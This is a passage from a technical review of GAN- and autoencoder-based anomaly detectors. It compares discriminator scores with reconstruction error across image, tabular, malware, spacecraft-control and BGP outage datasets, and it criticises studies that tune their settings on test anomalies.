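The formula for the optimal discriminator shows where the fence should stand. With the weight $\gamma$ it becomes $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + \gamma p_g)$, which equals $\alpha$ where

$$\frac{p_g}{p_{\text{data}}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\gamma}.$$

For MNIST, Ngo and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1, which puts the fence where generated images are 90 times as common as real ones. For CIFAR-10 they set both to 0.5, which lowers the ratio to 2, so the generator is trained to produce images much closer to the normal data.

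In two-dimensional experiments with well-chosen settings, the generated samples formed a tight ring around a Gaussian cloud of data. With other settings, they gathered on one side, formed a ring that was too wide, or mixed with the data. When they gathered on one side, the discriminator accepted most of the plane.

On images, Ngo and colleagues trained on nine classes and used the tenth as the anomaly. On MNIST, their method had a higher area under the precision–recall curve than four other methods for every digit but one. The area stayed high for the digits 1, 7 and 9, where the other methods did badly. On CIFAR-10, their method's AUROC was at least 0.60 for every class. For birds it was 0.60, while the AUROC of GANomaly, a detector that combines an autoencoder with a GAN, was just above 0.50.

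It is unclear whether the fence explains the CIFAR-10 results. With ships as the anomalies, the generated images looked fairly realistic, and their scores were spread over the whole range instead of clustering at 0.5. The mean score was 0.521 for ships and 0.505 for aeroplanes, so aeroplanes scored as slightly less normal than the anomalies even though they were in the training data. Frogs had the highest mean, 0.795.

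Ngo and colleagues also tested network traffic records from the KDD99 dataset. Because attacks outnumber ordinary connections in this dataset, they trained on the attacks and treated ordinary connections as anomalies. Their detector reached an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 0.95, with a spread of 0.02 between runs. An earlier GAN detector had 0.94 with a spread of 0.04, so the new one scored only slightly higher but was somewhat more stable. The method has three extra settings, which Ngo and colleagues tuned for each dataset. They mention no separate validation set, so the tuning may have used the test anomalies.

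### Shuffled images as negatives

A discriminator can also do without a generator. Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, made negatives by cutting each training image into 4 × 4 patches and putting them back in random order. Their discriminator $f$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[f(x)] - 10\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla f(x)\| - 1)^2\big].$$

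The first two terms are the Wasserstein critic's objective with shuffled images in place of generated ones. The third term keeps the slope of $f$ close to 1 at points on straight lines between normal and shuffled images, which approximately enforces the Lipschitz condition.

Tong and colleagues compared this discriminator directly with autoencoders. They trained all the networks on the digit 0, then ranked an all-black image among 1,000 zeros from the test set. A convolutional autoencoder scored the image as more normal than about 93% of the zeros, and two variants of the autoencoder did slightly worse. The discriminator scored it as more anomalous than all 1,000.

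This is the clearest case of a discriminator avoiding complexity bias, even though none of its negatives was a black image. A possible reason is that a shuffled zero has as many bright pixels as the original, but in the wrong places. A discriminator could learn to count bright pixels where zeros usually have them and subtract those elsewhere. A black image would then score 0, below any ordinary zero. But the test used only one anomalous image and one digit. Zeros are also among the most complex digits, so an autoencoder is especially likely to rank a black image wrongly against them.

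Their second test was contamination. They trained on one digit at a time, mixed in a growing share of other digits, and averaged the AUROC over all ten:

| Contamination | Autoencoder | Discriminator | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 1% | 0.925 | 0.937 | 0.965 |
| 5% | 0.868 | 0.923 | 0.936 |
| 10% | 0.832 | 0.901 | 0.912 |

On clean data the autoencoder was better, but 1% contamination was enough to put the discriminator ahead. The discriminator lost 0.039 between 0% and 10%, and the autoencoder lost 0.133. The combination was best throughout. (Later detectors also combine the two scores, among them *SAGEGAN* (2026), which looks for malware.)

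Tong and colleagues prove a bound on how much contamination can change the discriminator's average scores if the negatives follow the same distribution as the contaminating anomalies. In that case one can say more. If a share $c$ of the training data consists of anomalies, the objective without the slope penalty is

$$(1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[f] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{anomalous}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{anomalous}}[f] = (1-c)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{anomalous}}[f]\big).$$

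Contamination only multiplies the objective by $1-c$, so the best $f$ stays the same. However, the experiment used shuffled digits as negatives and whole digits as contamination, so the proof does not cover it. The discriminator's robustness in that experiment is an empirical finding.

The same pattern appeared in the health records of more than 28,000 HIV-positive veterans, where the anomalies were visits with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney disease. Reconstruction error became a much worse detector when anomalies made up just 0.3% of the training data, while the discriminator remained effective up to about 3%. These anomalies all resemble each other, so an autoencoder can easily learn them from a few examples.

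On CIFAR-10, shuffled negatives worked poorly. Each row below is a one-class test without contamination:

| Normal class | Autoencoder | Discriminator | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 0.683 | 0.597 | 0.723 |
| Cars | 0.454 | 0.663 | 0.497 |
| Birds | 0.677 | 0.411 | 0.652 |
| Dogs | 0.525 | 0.561 | 0.544 |
| Mean of all ten classes | 0.604 | 0.565 | 0.635 |

The two detectors fail on different classes. Tong and colleagues observe that autoencoders produce small errors on images close to the average training image. Many car pictures are far from that average because they have bright colours or white backgrounds, so normal cars get large errors. The discriminator did better on cars, although it often accepted trucks. The discriminator's inverted ranking for birds is harder to explain. Shuffling a photograph leaves sharp seams between the patches, and a network can probably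 use those seams to reject shuffled images without learning what a bird looks like.

### Selecting a discriminator with real anomalies

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, argue that plain GAN training produces good detectors, but only at some points during training. They saved the discriminator repeatedly and looked for a way to choose among the saved versions. Neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error worked, which they attribute to the generator becoming too good. Choosing the version that best separated normal data from a validation set of real anomalies did work.

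Their full objective for the discriminator has three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{anomalous}}[\log(1 - D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Setting $\lambda_o$ to zero gives ordinary GAN training, with real anomalies used only to select the discriminator. Kong and Ramanan also trained both networks on the internal features of an image classifier instead of pixels. The classifier was trained on the class labels of the normal data.

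One of their experiments compares the two scores of this report within a single network. A BiGAN is a GAN with an added encoder, so it can reconstruct an input as well as judge it. They trained BiGANs on six classes of a dataset, used the other four as anomalies, and averaged the AUROC over five random splits:

| Dataset | Reconstruction error, pixels | Discriminator, pixels | Reconstruction error, features | Discriminator, features |
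|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.973 |

The discriminator performed better in all six comparisons, and features gave better results than pixels in every case. For an ordinary GAN with a selected discriminator, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.971 from pixels and 0.973 from features. On TinyImageNet, with 20 classes as normal and 180 as anomalies, it was 0.795 from pixels and 0.907 from features.

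An AUROC of 0.97 from CIFAR-10 pixels is far above what Ngo and colleagues or Tong and colleagues found, although their tests split the classes differently. Part of the gap probably comes from how Kong and Ramanan selected their discriminators. They appear to have chosen each one on the same anomalies they used to report its AUROC, which favours versions that scored well by chance. This selection may also favour the discriminator over reconstruction error, if the discriminator's performance fluctuates more during training. A user who has no anomalies cannot make this selection.

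### Autoencoder outputs and batch statistics

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator without real anomalies by using a VAE's outputs as negatives. The discriminator learns to accept real image patches and to reject both the VAE's reconstructions of real patches and the patches it generates from random codes. Its cross-entropy loss has one term for each of these three kinds of patch. The VAE is trained to reconstruct its inputs and to fool the discriminator. Reconstructions lack fine detail, while generated images tend to have the wrong fine detail, so together they should teach the discriminator how much detail a normal image has.

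The discriminator also uses batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each feature by its mean and standard deviation over a batch of inputs. After training, such layers normally switch to averages learned during training. Caetano and colleagues found that this ruined detection. They trained a version on whole ImageNet images and tested it on similar images from new classes and on more distant collections, such as textures and plants:

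| Statistics used for rescaling | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, distant images |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 0.384 | 0.345 |
| Batch of 1 image | 0.649 | 0.709 |
| Batch of 16 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Batch of 64 | 0.993 | 0.961 |
| Batch of 256 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

The ranking was inverted with the learned averages and almost perfect with a batch of 256, but every batch consisted entirely of normal images or entirely of anomalies. Deciding whether 256 images together come from a different source is much easier than deciding it for one image, and a user could not sort images into such batches without already knowing which were anomalous.

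*DisCoPatch* builds the batch from a single image. The final detector cuts 64 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels from each image, rescales features over those patches, and averages their scores. Its AUROC was 0.951 on similar images and 0.966 on distant ones. The best of the other methods tested, all based on pre-trained networks, reached 0.897 and 0.978. *DisCoPatch* took about 1.6 milliseconds per image, while the others took 9 to 31.

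Batch statistics help detection but do not fully account for it. When the researchers replaced batch normalization with a layer that rescales each patch separately over groups of features, and retrained, the AUROC was still 0.850 on similar images and 0.810 on distant ones. The inverted ranking in the table therefore reflects the switch in statistics after training more than a general property of discriminators.

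Surprisingly, a network that processes only small patches and uses no class labels beats classifiers at detecting new classes. The discriminator may be responding to differences between the image collections in how people gathered, resized or compressed the pictures, instead of to the subject. The benchmark cannot rule this out, because each set of anomalies comes from a different collection.

### How closely negatives must match the anomalies

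For a Lipschitz discriminator, the answer can be put as an inequality. Let $P$ be the normal data, $Q$ the negatives and $A$ the anomalies that turn up later, and let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance. The average score of the optimal discriminator drops by $W(P,Q)$ from the normal data to the negatives. From the negatives to the anomalies, the Lipschitz condition allows it to rise by at most $W(Q,A)$. So

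$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_A[f] \;\ge\; W(P,Q) - W(Q,A).$$

The anomalies are certain to score lower on average than the normal data if the negatives lie closer to the anomalies than to the normal data. If the negatives are 5 units from the normal data and 2 from the anomalies, the average scores differ by at least 3. If they are instead 6 units from the anomalies, the inequality gives no guarantee, although the discriminator may still succeed, as it did with the black image. Tong and colleagues also conclude from a related inequality that negatives closer to the true anomalies give better guarantees.

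Kong and Ramanan measured how well discriminators detect anomalies from a dataset that was not used to train or select them. They used TinyImageNet as normal data and CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes (street scenes) as anomalies. They trained or selected each discriminator with one of the four anomaly datasets and tested it on all four. The averages below cover only the twelve pairings in which the test anomalies came from a different dataset.

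| Negatives used in training | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed dataset only | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Generated only, with the borrowed dataset used for selection | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Both borrowed and generated | 0.96 | 0.98 |

When trained with only borrowed negatives, the pixel discriminator had an AUROC of 0.999 on anomalies from the same dataset as the negatives, but it was no better than guessing on other datasets. After training against CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, its AUROC on MNIST digits was 0.101. Generated negatives removed most of this dependence on the source of the negatives. For the feature discriminator, it made little difference whether borrowed images were used in training or only in the selection.

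Selection could still produce a poor detector. A pixel discriminator selected using CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.550 on MNIST, while one selected using SVHN had an AUROC of 0.993. Performance on complex photographs apparently did not reliably predict performance on simple digits.

These tests may also be easier than they look. TinyImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels, and Kong and Ramanan enlarged the smaller CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST images to match, which blurred them. A discriminator that learned to reject this blur in one of the three datasets would also reject it in the other two. This could explain why a pixel discriminator trained against CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.999 on SVHN, even though the two datasets look nothing alike.

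Their experiment on street scenes has no such shortcut, since normal and anomalous pixels come from the same photographs. The anomalies were pixels from objects outside Cityscapes' 19 labelled classes, such as strollers. A GAN trained without real anomalies scored 0.549 on pixels and 0.709 on features. A discriminator trained on features of real anomalous pixels, with no generated ones, scored 0.861, and adding generated negatives raised this only to 0.885. Real anomalies of the right type helped far more here than generated ones. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, who built on OpenGAN in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), state that anomalies borrowed for training help only when they closely resemble those in the test, and that they rarely do.

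*DisCoPatch* shows a similar pattern on damaged images. The researchers applied 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, each at five strengths. The discriminator's average AUROC was 0.998 for Gaussian noise and 0.988 for Gaussian blur, both of which change fine detail in the way the VAE's imitations do. For JPEG compression it averaged 0.818, below the best competing method's 0.887. It also fell from 0.836 at the mildest setting to 0.781 at the strongest, so heavier damage was harder to detect. JPEG compression leaves blocky artefacts that a VAE does not produce. ImageNet's own pictures are also JPEG files, so the discriminator may have learned to accept such artefacts as normal.

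## Comparisons of many detectors under the same conditions

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a detector and compare it with older ones. The inventors choose the datasets and the competing detectors, and they know how to get the best out of their own method. For example, the paper that introduced adVAE, a VAE variant, reported that it beat a plain VAE and several GANs on tabular data. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, later compared 24 detectors on 40 tabular datasets, giving each an equal chance at tuning. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 13.4 for adVAE and 6.5 for the plain VAE. Some of the gap may come from Škvára and colleagues' version of adVAE, because the published code had no training loop and they had to write one.

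Older methods often look worse than they are because researchers rarely tune them. The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the normal data, had the best average rank of the 24 detectors, at 2.9. Most papers use it with one standard type of boundary and one or two default values. When Škvára and colleagues restricted it this way, its average rank fell to 8.1 and its AUROC dropped by 0.06 on average, which put it behind the VAE.

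### Tuning with known anomalies

Someone has to choose the detector settings that training does not determine, such as the size of the code, the number of layers and, if the score has several terms, their weights. The usual method is to try many settings and keep the one with the highest AUROC, but this requires labelled anomalies, which a user with only normal data does not have.

Rafiee Sevyeri and Fevens (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Generative Adversarial Network on Anomaly Detection*, trained a GAN together with an autoencoder and scored inputs by

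$$A(x) = \lambda\sum|f(x) - f(\hat{x})| + (1-\lambda)\sum|x - \hat{x}| + \beta\sum|E(x) - E(\hat{x})|.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the copy of $x$, $f$ gives the discriminator's internal features, and $E$ is the encoder. They used experiments to choose $\lambda = 0.8$ and, depending on the dataset, a $\beta$ of 0.5 or 1. On a set of 260 blood images, half of them from leukaemia patients, they plotted the AUROC of three detectors against $\lambda$ and then reported each detector's result at a favourable $\lambda$. Their validation images were all normal, so the AUROCs in that plot must come from test images. Their detector reached 0.973 and AnoGAN 0.757, but AnoGAN's result had a standard deviation of 0.241 over three runs.

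Their detector's ranking also depends on which detectors they compared it with. With nine MNIST digits as normal data and the tenth as the anomaly, it averaged 0.625, compared with 0.509 and 0.572 for two earlier GAN detectors. Plain autoencoders did better than all three in similar tests by Yoon and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

Trying more settings also raises the best result by luck alone. Suppose every setting of a detector has a true AUROC of 0.85, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 5 measurements then averages about 0.885, and the best of 450 about 0.94. Tuning on the test data therefore raises the measured AUROC more for a detector with many settings than for one with few, even if all the settings are equally good.

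### Thirty-five tabular datasets

Škvára and colleagues (2018) measured how much the available labels matter by comparing six detectors on 35 tabular datasets. Earlier researchers had made these datasets from ordinary classification and regression problems by dividing the examples into normal and anomalous. Škvára and colleagues trained every detector on clean normal data, and anomalies made up 5% of each test set.

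Two of the detectors are classical. The nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by its average distance to the $k$ closest training examples. The isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to inputs that it can isolate in few splits.

Škvára and colleagues chose the settings in four ways. The most generous method picked the settings with the highest AUROC on the test set, which they call "obviously cheating" but which shows the best a detector could achieve. For the second, they added some anomalies to the training data after training and used all the labels in that mixed set. The last two methods imitate an analyst who checks only the most suspicious cases by hand. For these, the researchers took the 5% or 1% of examples in the mixed set with the highest scores and kept the setting that had the largest share of real anomalies among them.

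The table gives the average rank of each detector over the 35 datasets, so lower is better:

| Detector | Settings tried | Test labels | Training labels | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-matching GAN | 450 | 1.99 | 2.33 | 3.49 | 4.30 |
| VAE | 75 | 2.07 | 2.84 | 2.73 | 2.93 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 3.47 | 3.63 | 3.24 | 3.13 |
| GAN | 90 | 3.90 | 4.46 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 3.94 | 3.13 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
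| Isolation forest | 2 | 5.63 | 4.61 | 4.07 | 3.53 |

As labels became scarcer, the feature-matching GAN fell from first place to fifth and nearest neighbours rose from fifth to first. With test labels, the detectors with more settings tried ranked higher, except for the plain GAN. Luck probably explains part of this, though a larger set of settings may also include a better one.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. For $k$ detectors on $N$ datasets, the Nemenyi test counts two average ranks as different only if the gap exceeds

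$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is a tabulated value, about 2.85 for six detectors at the 5% level. With 35 datasets the threshold is 1.27. By this standard, the feature-matching GAN beat nearest neighbours when it had the test labels (a gap of 1.95) and lost to them when it had only the top 1% (a gap of 2.16). The autoencoder never differed significantly from nearest neighbours in either direction.

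Ranks also don't show how much AUROC a detector loses. Averaged over the individual datasets, the AUROC of the feature-matching GAN fell from 0.95 with test labels to 0.80 with the top 1%, and that of the plain GAN fell from 0.90 to 0.76. (The paper's summary row lists 0.85 and 0.80 for the top 1%, which do not match the figures above it.) The autoencoder fell from 0.91 to 0.86, and nearest neighbours only from 0.90 to 0.88. There were exceptions, such as sonar echoes, where the feature-matching GAN still reached 0.93 with the top 1% and nearest neighbours reached 0.81.

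The top-1% rule is unreliable for choosing settings on small datasets. In a set of 100 examples, it covers only one, so many settings tie and the choice between them is close to random. This matters most when a detector's settings differ widely in quality.

The GAN results do not isolate the discriminator, because the score was

$$-(1-\lambda)\log D(x) + \lambda\,\|x - G(z)\|,$$

with six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 among the settings. The second term plays the part of a reconstruction error, but $z$ is a random draw, so $G(z)$ is an arbitrary generated example instead of a copy of $x$. Unless $\lambda$ is 0, this adds noise to the score.

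Nearest neighbours were also much faster to set up, taking 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 276 for the autoencoder and 845 for the GAN. But each new input requires a search through the training data, which becomes slow when there are many examples.

### Twenty-four detectors

The 2020 study covered 40 tabular and 6 image datasets. For each detector and dataset, Škvára and colleagues drew 100 random settings and limited training to 24 hours per setting, and in total they trained more than 1.3 million models. They then chose the settings in two ways, either with half of all the anomalies in the validation set or with none. Here are the average ranks on tabular data for some of the 24 detectors:

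| Detector | With anomalies | Without anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| VAE | 6.5 | 10.4 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| RealNVP (a normalizing flow) | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| GANomaly | 10.3 | 11.6 |
| Feature-matching GAN | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| GAN | 12.0 | 15.4 |

The Wasserstein autoencoder is a VAE with a different penalty on its codes. The two GANs appear to use $1 - D(x)$ alone, so this study is a better test of the discriminator score than the one from 2018. The GANs ranked below the autoencoders in both columns. MOGAAL, which trains several generators against one discriminator and uses the same score, came last in both, although its inventors had reported good results. Škvára and colleagues could not explain why.

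Both families did worse when no anomalies were available for choosing settings, partly because of the selection rule. For the neural networks, Škvára and colleagues kept the setting with the lowest anomaly score on held-out normal data. This rule suits a normalizing flow, which cannot assign a high density to every input. An autoencoder can have a low error on every input, so the rule favours wide codes that reproduce anomalies too. On the chest X-rays of Cai and colleagues, for example, it would have chosen a far wider code than the one that detected anomalies best.

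The rule can fail completely for a discriminator, because one that outputs 1 for every input satisfies it perfectly. This seems to have happened on Fashion-MNIST. When the settings were chosen without anomalies, the feature-matching GAN had an AUROC of 0.50 for boots, coats, sandals and trousers, as a detector with a constant score would. When anomalies were used to choose the settings, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.98 on the same classes. So some of the discriminators could detect these anomalies, but a user without anomalies to test on had no way to tell which.

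The classical methods had an advantage in this comparison because they ran with default settings that other researchers had already found to work on similar data. A neural network whose architecture must fit the dataset has no comparable defaults.

Choosing a detector's settings with only a few known anomalies can work worse than using none, because settings that catch those few may miss others. When Škvára and colleagues reduced the number of anomalies in the validation set, many detectors did worse than with the clean rule, which uses none. The one-class SVM was affected most, and the VAE to some extent. Nearest neighbours, the Wasserstein autoencoder and RealNVP lost less performance.

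Even after a study of this size, the ranking of many detectors remains uncertain. The researchers estimate that it would take another 51 datasets to make the gap between the one-class SVM and the VAE statistically significant.

### Statistical and semantic anomalies

On images, the results depended on what made an input anomalous. Škvára and colleagues call an anomaly statistical if it lies where normal data are rare, and semantic if it differs from normal data only in the aspect that a person cares about. Suppose a detector is meant to learn what birds look like, and most of its training pictures show a bird against the sky. A bird on grass is then a statistical anomaly, and an aeroplane in the sky is a semantic one.

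They inspected the images and classed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the industrial photographs of MVTec-AD and a set of corrupted digits as statistical. They classed CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have varied backgrounds, as semantic. They also cite the detectors' different behaviour as support for this division, so the division cannot by itself explain that behaviour.

VAEs and Wasserstein autoencoders had the best average ranks on the statistical images when anomalies were available, though their lead over most other detectors was not significant. Autoencoders also did well without anomalies.

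On the semantic images, the feature-matching GAN was by far the best detector when the validation set contained anomalies, and the worst when it did not. Nearest neighbours and the one-class SVM showed the opposite pattern. Škvára and colleagues suggest that using enough known anomalies to choose among many settings starts to resemble supervised training, except that it selects settings instead of fitting weights. A GAN is well suited to this because its discriminators differ so much between settings.

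Even the best AUROCs on these images were poor, at 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on SVHN. These were mostly one-class tests, so complexity bias is a smaller problem than in tests between datasets. To show how little information a detector needs, Škvára and colleagues counted the blue pixels in each picture and labelled pictures with few blue pixels anomalous. With aeroplanes as the normal class, this rule had an AUROC of 0.68, about as good as many of the trained networks.

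### Advice on autoencoders

Škvára and colleagues recommend the VAE or the Wasserstein autoencoder as a first choice, because both gave consistent results with a moderate amount of computation. For semantic anomalies, they recommend the feature-matching GAN only to users with many known anomalies and a lot of computing power. When few anomalies are known, they favour methods that model the likelihood more exactly, and they count nearest neighbours, flows and autoencoders among these.

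For tabular data without known anomalies, nearest neighbours are a better place to start than the VAE. They ranked well ahead of it (6.0 against 10.4) and need almost no tuning.

The VAE's result also depends on how one computes its score. Škvára and colleagues got the best results when the decoder predicted a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for every feature as well as a value $f_i(z)$. Leaving out a constant, the score for a code $z$ is then

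$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i - f_i(z))^2}{2\sigma_i^2(z)} + \log\sigma_i(z)\right].$$

The same error adds less to this sum when the network predicts that it will reconstruct the feature poorly. The division therefore works somewhat like a learned correction for complexity.

Averaging the score over 100 random codes from the encoder nearly always beat using the encoder's mean code. However, it raised the average prediction time from 0.11 to 12.1 seconds in the version with one shared variance. Adding the VAE's penalty on the code did not help. The best of these variants ranked from 3rd to 15th, depending on the dataset.

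### Combined scores

Many GAN detectors do not rely on the discriminator's verdict and combine it, or its internal features, with a reconstruction error. AnoGAN's search for the closest generated image minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum|x - G(z)| + \lambda\sum|f(x) - f(G(z))|,$$

where $f$ again stands for the discriminator's features. The value it reaches after the last step is the anomaly score. Schlegl and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 after experiments on pictures of faces, so they did not tune it on the retina scans. When they replaced the GAN with an autoencoder that also trained against a discriminator, and kept the form of the score, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73. They found that this autoencoder tended to adapt to the abnormal images, and so copied them too well.

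The search makes AnoGAN slow. In *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018) found that AnoGAN took 10.5 seconds to process a batch of 32 SVHN images. Their own detector, ALAD, took about 10.5 milliseconds because it trains an encoder $E$ alongside the generator and reconstructs each image in one pass, as $\hat{x} = G(E(x))$.

ALAD has a discriminator that judges pairs of images. It learns to accept an image paired with itself, $(x, x)$, and to reject an image paired with its copy, $(x, \hat{x})$. The anomaly score is the difference between the two pairs in the last layer before the output:

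$$A(x) = \|f(x, x) - f(x, \hat{x})\|_1.$$

Zenati and colleagues avoid the discriminator's final output because it would carry no information at the GAN equilibrium.

### Four scores from one network

Zenati and colleagues also tested their choice of score. They trained ALAD and then scored the same reconstructions in four ways, so that only the score changed. They used SVHN and CIFAR-10 as one-class tests, along with KDD99, which contains network connections, and Arrhythmia, which contains measurements from heart patients.

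| Score | SVHN, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AUROC | KDD99, F1 | Arrhythmia, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pixel or feature error | 0.578 | 0.607 | 0.919 | 0.473 |
| Root of squared error | 0.583 | 0.601 | 0.939 | 0.467 |
| Discriminator output | 0.504 | 0.540 | 0.929 | 0.382 |
| Discriminator features | 0.575 | 0.607 | 0.950 | 0.515 |

The discriminator's output was the worst score on three of the four datasets and no better than guessing on SVHN. Its features helped on the tabular data but did not improve on plain reconstruction error on the images. On KDD99 they also reduced the standard deviation between runs to 0.002, compared with 0.063 for the absolute error. Zenati and colleagues computed the F1 scores by flagging a share of inputs equal to the share of anomalies, which a user would need to know.

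This agrees with AnoGAN's results on retina scans, where the discriminator's output alone was also much weaker than reconstruction error. But it conflicts with Kong and Ramanan's BiGAN experiments, in which the discriminator beat reconstruction error in all six comparisons. The most likely explanation is that the groups selected their networks differently. Kong and Ramanan used real anomalies to choose among saved discriminators, while Zenati and colleagues removed all anomalies from their validation data. The feature-matching GAN also depended on known anomalies. However, the two discriminators differ somewhat, because the one in ALAD scores how well an image matches its reconstruction rather than whether a single image looks real.

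### Weighting the terms

Combined scores differ in how much weight they give each term. Schlegl and colleagues gave the discriminator's features a weight of 0.1, while Rafiee Sevyeri and Fevens found that all three detectors they tested worked better with large weights, and settled on 0.8 or 0.9. These values are compatible because the terms are sums over different numbers of pixels and features, so a weight that suits one network is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

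*SAGEGAN*, a malware detector from September 2026, adds the two scores with equal weights. It turns each program file into an image of 256 by 256 pixels with three channels and computes

$$s(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_1 - \ell(x),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the discriminator's output before the sigmoid that would turn it into a probability. For an optimal discriminator, $\ell$ is the logarithm of $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so the sum combines a distance with a density ratio, and the two have no common unit.

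Equal weights don't give the reconstruction error and the discriminator output equal influence. An average error of 0.01 per value adds up to about 1,966 over the whole image, which far outweighs a discriminator output of 5. If the code averages over the image instead, the error is 0.01 and the discriminator output determines almost all of the combined score. Denouden and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each term by its standard deviation on normal data, which requires no anomalous examples.

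*SAGEGAN* trained on 10,000 harmless programs and reached an AUROC of 0.898 on malware. In the same test, a basic GAN reached 0.625, a faster version of AnoGAN 0.794 and GANomaly 0.847. The researchers chose the saved network by its AUROC on a validation set that included malware, so a user without malware samples could not repeat the selection. They also report 10,820 malware files in the whole collection and the same number in the test set, which leaves none for a separate validation set.

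### A reinforcement-learning benchmark

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on data streamed while a trained controller lands a simulated spacecraft. A third of the way through the flight, one of nine kinds of fault begins, such as noisy sensors, delayed readings or a stuck engine. Each of the eight detectors was trained on 30 normal flights, and none was a GAN.

The table gives averages over the nine faults. The third column is the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty moments, and the last is the number of steps from the fault to the first alarm.

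| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Statistics over a time window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Disagreement between networks | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Divergence of nearby paths | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
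| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

The autoencoder ranked fifth and was not the best detector for any fault. Some faults are hard to detect from reconstruction error. A delayed reading, for example, is a normal state that arrives up to ten steps late, so a network that reconstructs one state at a time would reconstruct it with little error. The best detector for delayed readings predicted the next state from the current state and the controller's action, with an AUROC of 0.697.

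The benchmark compares each faulty moment with the same moment of a normal flight, because some scores rise towards the end of any flight. Without this matching, the divergence of nearby paths would have had an AUROC of 0.901 instead of 0.539. The autoencoder's score was not higher late in normal flights, so it did not have this problem.

The researchers set the alarm thresholds using normal flights alone, which is closer to real use than the tuning in most GAN papers. The best-ranked detector was the slowest to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal data. The researchers present the ranking as an example of what the benchmark can measure, and one spacecraft simulation is not enough to establish a general order.

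### Detectors built on pre-trained features

None of these comparisons includes a detector that uses features from a large network pre-trained on other images. *DisCoPatch* directly compares a discriminator with such detectors. It beat the best of them on images similar to ImageNet's and came close on more distant ones. But this result does not carry over to the discriminator of an ordinary GAN, because DisCoPatch uses chosen negatives and averages over patches.

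One can also compute either score on a classifier's features instead of pixels. In Kong and Ramanan's experiments on SVHN, this helped more than switching from reconstruction error to the discriminator, though their classifier was trained with the class labels of the normal data. A suitable network is still necessary, since the networks of You and colleagues learned to copy defects even though they worked on pre-trained features.

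Reconstruction error on raw pixels performs worst. In one-class tests on CIFAR-10, both Tong and colleagues and Zenati and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 0.6 with it.

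## Detectors in physics, medicine and network monitoring

### Internet outages

The tens of thousands of networks that make up the internet exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Routers send an update when a route appears, changes or disappears, and public collectors record these updates. *The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection* (Adebayo, 2025) used such records, rather than live traffic, to test whether reconstruction error would have revealed real disruptions.

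Adebayo used an LSTM autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs a sequence instead of a single input. Each step of a sequence held 37 measurements, such as the numbers of routes announced and withdrawn. Adebayo trained the autoencoder only on ordinary traffic and set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of its errors on held-out ordinary traffic, so about 1% of ordinary sequences would raise a false alarm.

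| Event | Sequences detected | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated storm of route changes | 98.15% | Mostly far above normal |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | 0.78% | Mostly within the normal range |
| Moscow power blackout, 2005 | 0% | Near zero, below the normal median |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 0% | Near zero, below the normal median |

Flagging sequences at random with the same false-alarm rate would have caught about 1% of each event. The detector did no better on WannaCry, and worse on the blackout and Slammer.

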